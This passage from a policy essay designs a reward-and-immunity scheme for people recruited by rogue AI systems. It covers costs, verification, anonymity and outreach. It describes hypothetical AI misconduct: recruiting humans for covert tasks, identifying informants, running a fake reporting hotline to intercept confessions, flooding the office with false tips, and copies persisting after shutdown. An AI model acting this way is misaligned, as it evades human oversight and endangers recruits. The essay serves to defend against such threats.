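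The office should offer immunity to every recruit who comes forward before investigators have identified them. Limiting it to the first would make little sense, since most recruits don't know of anyone else who might confess before them. Each may also hold only one piece of the evidence. For example, the courier knows the address, but someone else rented the server. The office could pay later informants less, as Idowu and colleagues propose for AI agents. *Extinction Bounties* would give the whole reward to the first informant, which leaves the second with no financial reason to talk.

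### Paying when there is nobody to fine

American reward programs get most of their money from the penalties wrongdoers pay. The think tank IAPS, in its *Issue Brief* on the chip bill, expects the new program to pay for itself the same way. But an AI system may leave no assets to recover, and its developer may owe no penalty, either because it obeyed every rule or because thieves copied the model and are running it somewhere else. So the reward fund needs another source of money, such as taxes or a yearly levy on AI developers.

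Developers who help pay for the scheme should not decide who gets a reward, because confirming a report would often mean admitting that their own system had gone wrong.

Checking reports could easily cost more than the rewards. Suppose 10,000 people report each year, each report costs $500 to check, and 1 percent are genuine. The office would spend $5 million to find 100 true leads, or $50,000 for each. If all 100 came from couriers, rewards of $1,300 each would add only $130,000. Paying them ten times as much would raise the total cost by less than a quarter if the number of false reports stayed the same, but larger rewards would probably attract more of them.

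A quick first check would save far more. If it cost $20 a report and rejected 90 percent of the false reports but also 10 percent of the genuine ones, the office would spend $740,000 to find 90 leads, or about $8,200 each. The office would also lose ten real informants, one of whom might have known about the worst plan. A sensible first check would therefore set a lower bar for reports of serious harm.

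With the full $500 check and two insiders a year at $2.25 million each, the scheme would cost about $9.6 million a year, or about 6 percent of what the SEC paid informants in fiscal 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the number of reports, which nobody can predict.

The office should pay for verified leads without waiting for convictions. A lead is verified once investigators have matched the recruit's messages with the developer's logs, a bank transfer or another record she could not have altered. Because her payment doesn't depend on anyone going to prison, she has no financial reason to slant her testimony. She also gets paid even if the authorities never collect a fine.

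### Protecting recruits and reaching them

At least 57 percent of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for the worst cases and anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform. Liu and colleagues use a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves a message came from some member of a group without revealing which one.

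Anonymity protects a recruit less if the AI can guess who informed on it from the contents of the report or the timing of the developer's investigation. Developers could make guessing harder by inspecting their systems at random as well as after tips, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. If other copies of the AI are running elsewhere, the recruit may need protection long after the developer has shut down its own copies.

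The scheme would be hard to publicize because many recruits don't know whom they work for. Beri and Baker recommend press releases and mandatory training, which would reach an AI company's staff but not a courier. A courier is more likely to see a notice on the site that hires her. RentAHuman, for example, could show a notice next to every task that arrives through a connection meant for software. About a third of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected would have carried this notice.

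The notice should describe the job, since the worker can't identify the employer. It might mention requests for secrecy, login codes or help with part of a task that nobody will explain. The worker should not have to prove that an AI hired her, because the office can find that out more easily. If the employer turns out to be a human fraudster, the office can pass the report to the police. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service for people who aren't sure they have grounds to report. A courier who suspects something is wrong would need this service more than most.

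Committed believers would probably ignore such a notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists the exploitation of vulnerable users among seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI, so chatbot companies have reason to look for these users themselves. People who once believed a chatbot's story may be the best messengers, as former fighters were in radio broadcasts in central Africa.

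### What the scheme has to withstand

An AI that learned of the scheme could pay its recruits more, or hold back some of their pay until the work was done. Liu and colleagues expect colluding robots to use a similar tactic, demanding a deposit that any informer loses. If the AI owed the courier $1,000, due after the last delivery, the reward needed to persuade her to inform would rise from $1,300 to $2,300. The office could reimburse her for wages she can prove she lost. It can't outbid an AI that has stolen a fortune, but it can offer immunity, which the AI can't.

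More worryingly, the AI might run the hotline itself. A recruit searching for where to report might reach a convincing copy of the office's website, and her confession would go to the system she is trying to expose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a similar problem, where a country or company that is breaking an agreement blocks or alters whistleblowers' messages. It suggests that employees could report in person at a building the inspectors have secured, though bringing in every employee of a company with 100,000 staff would be impractical. That would be less of a problem here, because few recruits would need to make the trip. A recruit could begin her report online and confirm it at a police station, where an officer would check that the office had received it.

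Fabricated tips could come from people who want the reward, or from an AI trying to hide a genuine report among thousands of false ones. Liu and colleagues require a deposit with every report and refund it if the report is valid. A false report with a one in a thousand chance of earning the courier's $1,300 is worth $1.30 on average, so even a $20 deposit would make filing it unprofitable. But $20 may be a lot to a courier, so the office could waive the deposit for anyone who supplied original messages and a payment record. The same chance at the insider's reward is worth $2,250, so a small deposit wouldn't deter false claims. Claims for that reward should have to include details that investigators can check against the company's own logs.

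People could also pose as recruits. A man could tell his own AI agent to hire him for something suspicious, save the messages and report it. If this cost him $200, he would make $1,100 from the courier's reward. Beri and Baker would keep every reward below the sanction, so that a whistleblower and a wrongdoer can't profit by staging a violation together. That rule doesn't work here because nobody fines the AI.

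The office therefore has to find out who set up the agent before it pays in full, and to treat staged recruitment as fraud. Investigating conflicts with the need to pay quickly. As a compromise, the office could pay the courier $200 as soon as it verified her messages, and the other $1,100 once investigators confirmed that neither she nor anyone she knew controlled the AI. The impostor would then only get back what he had spent.
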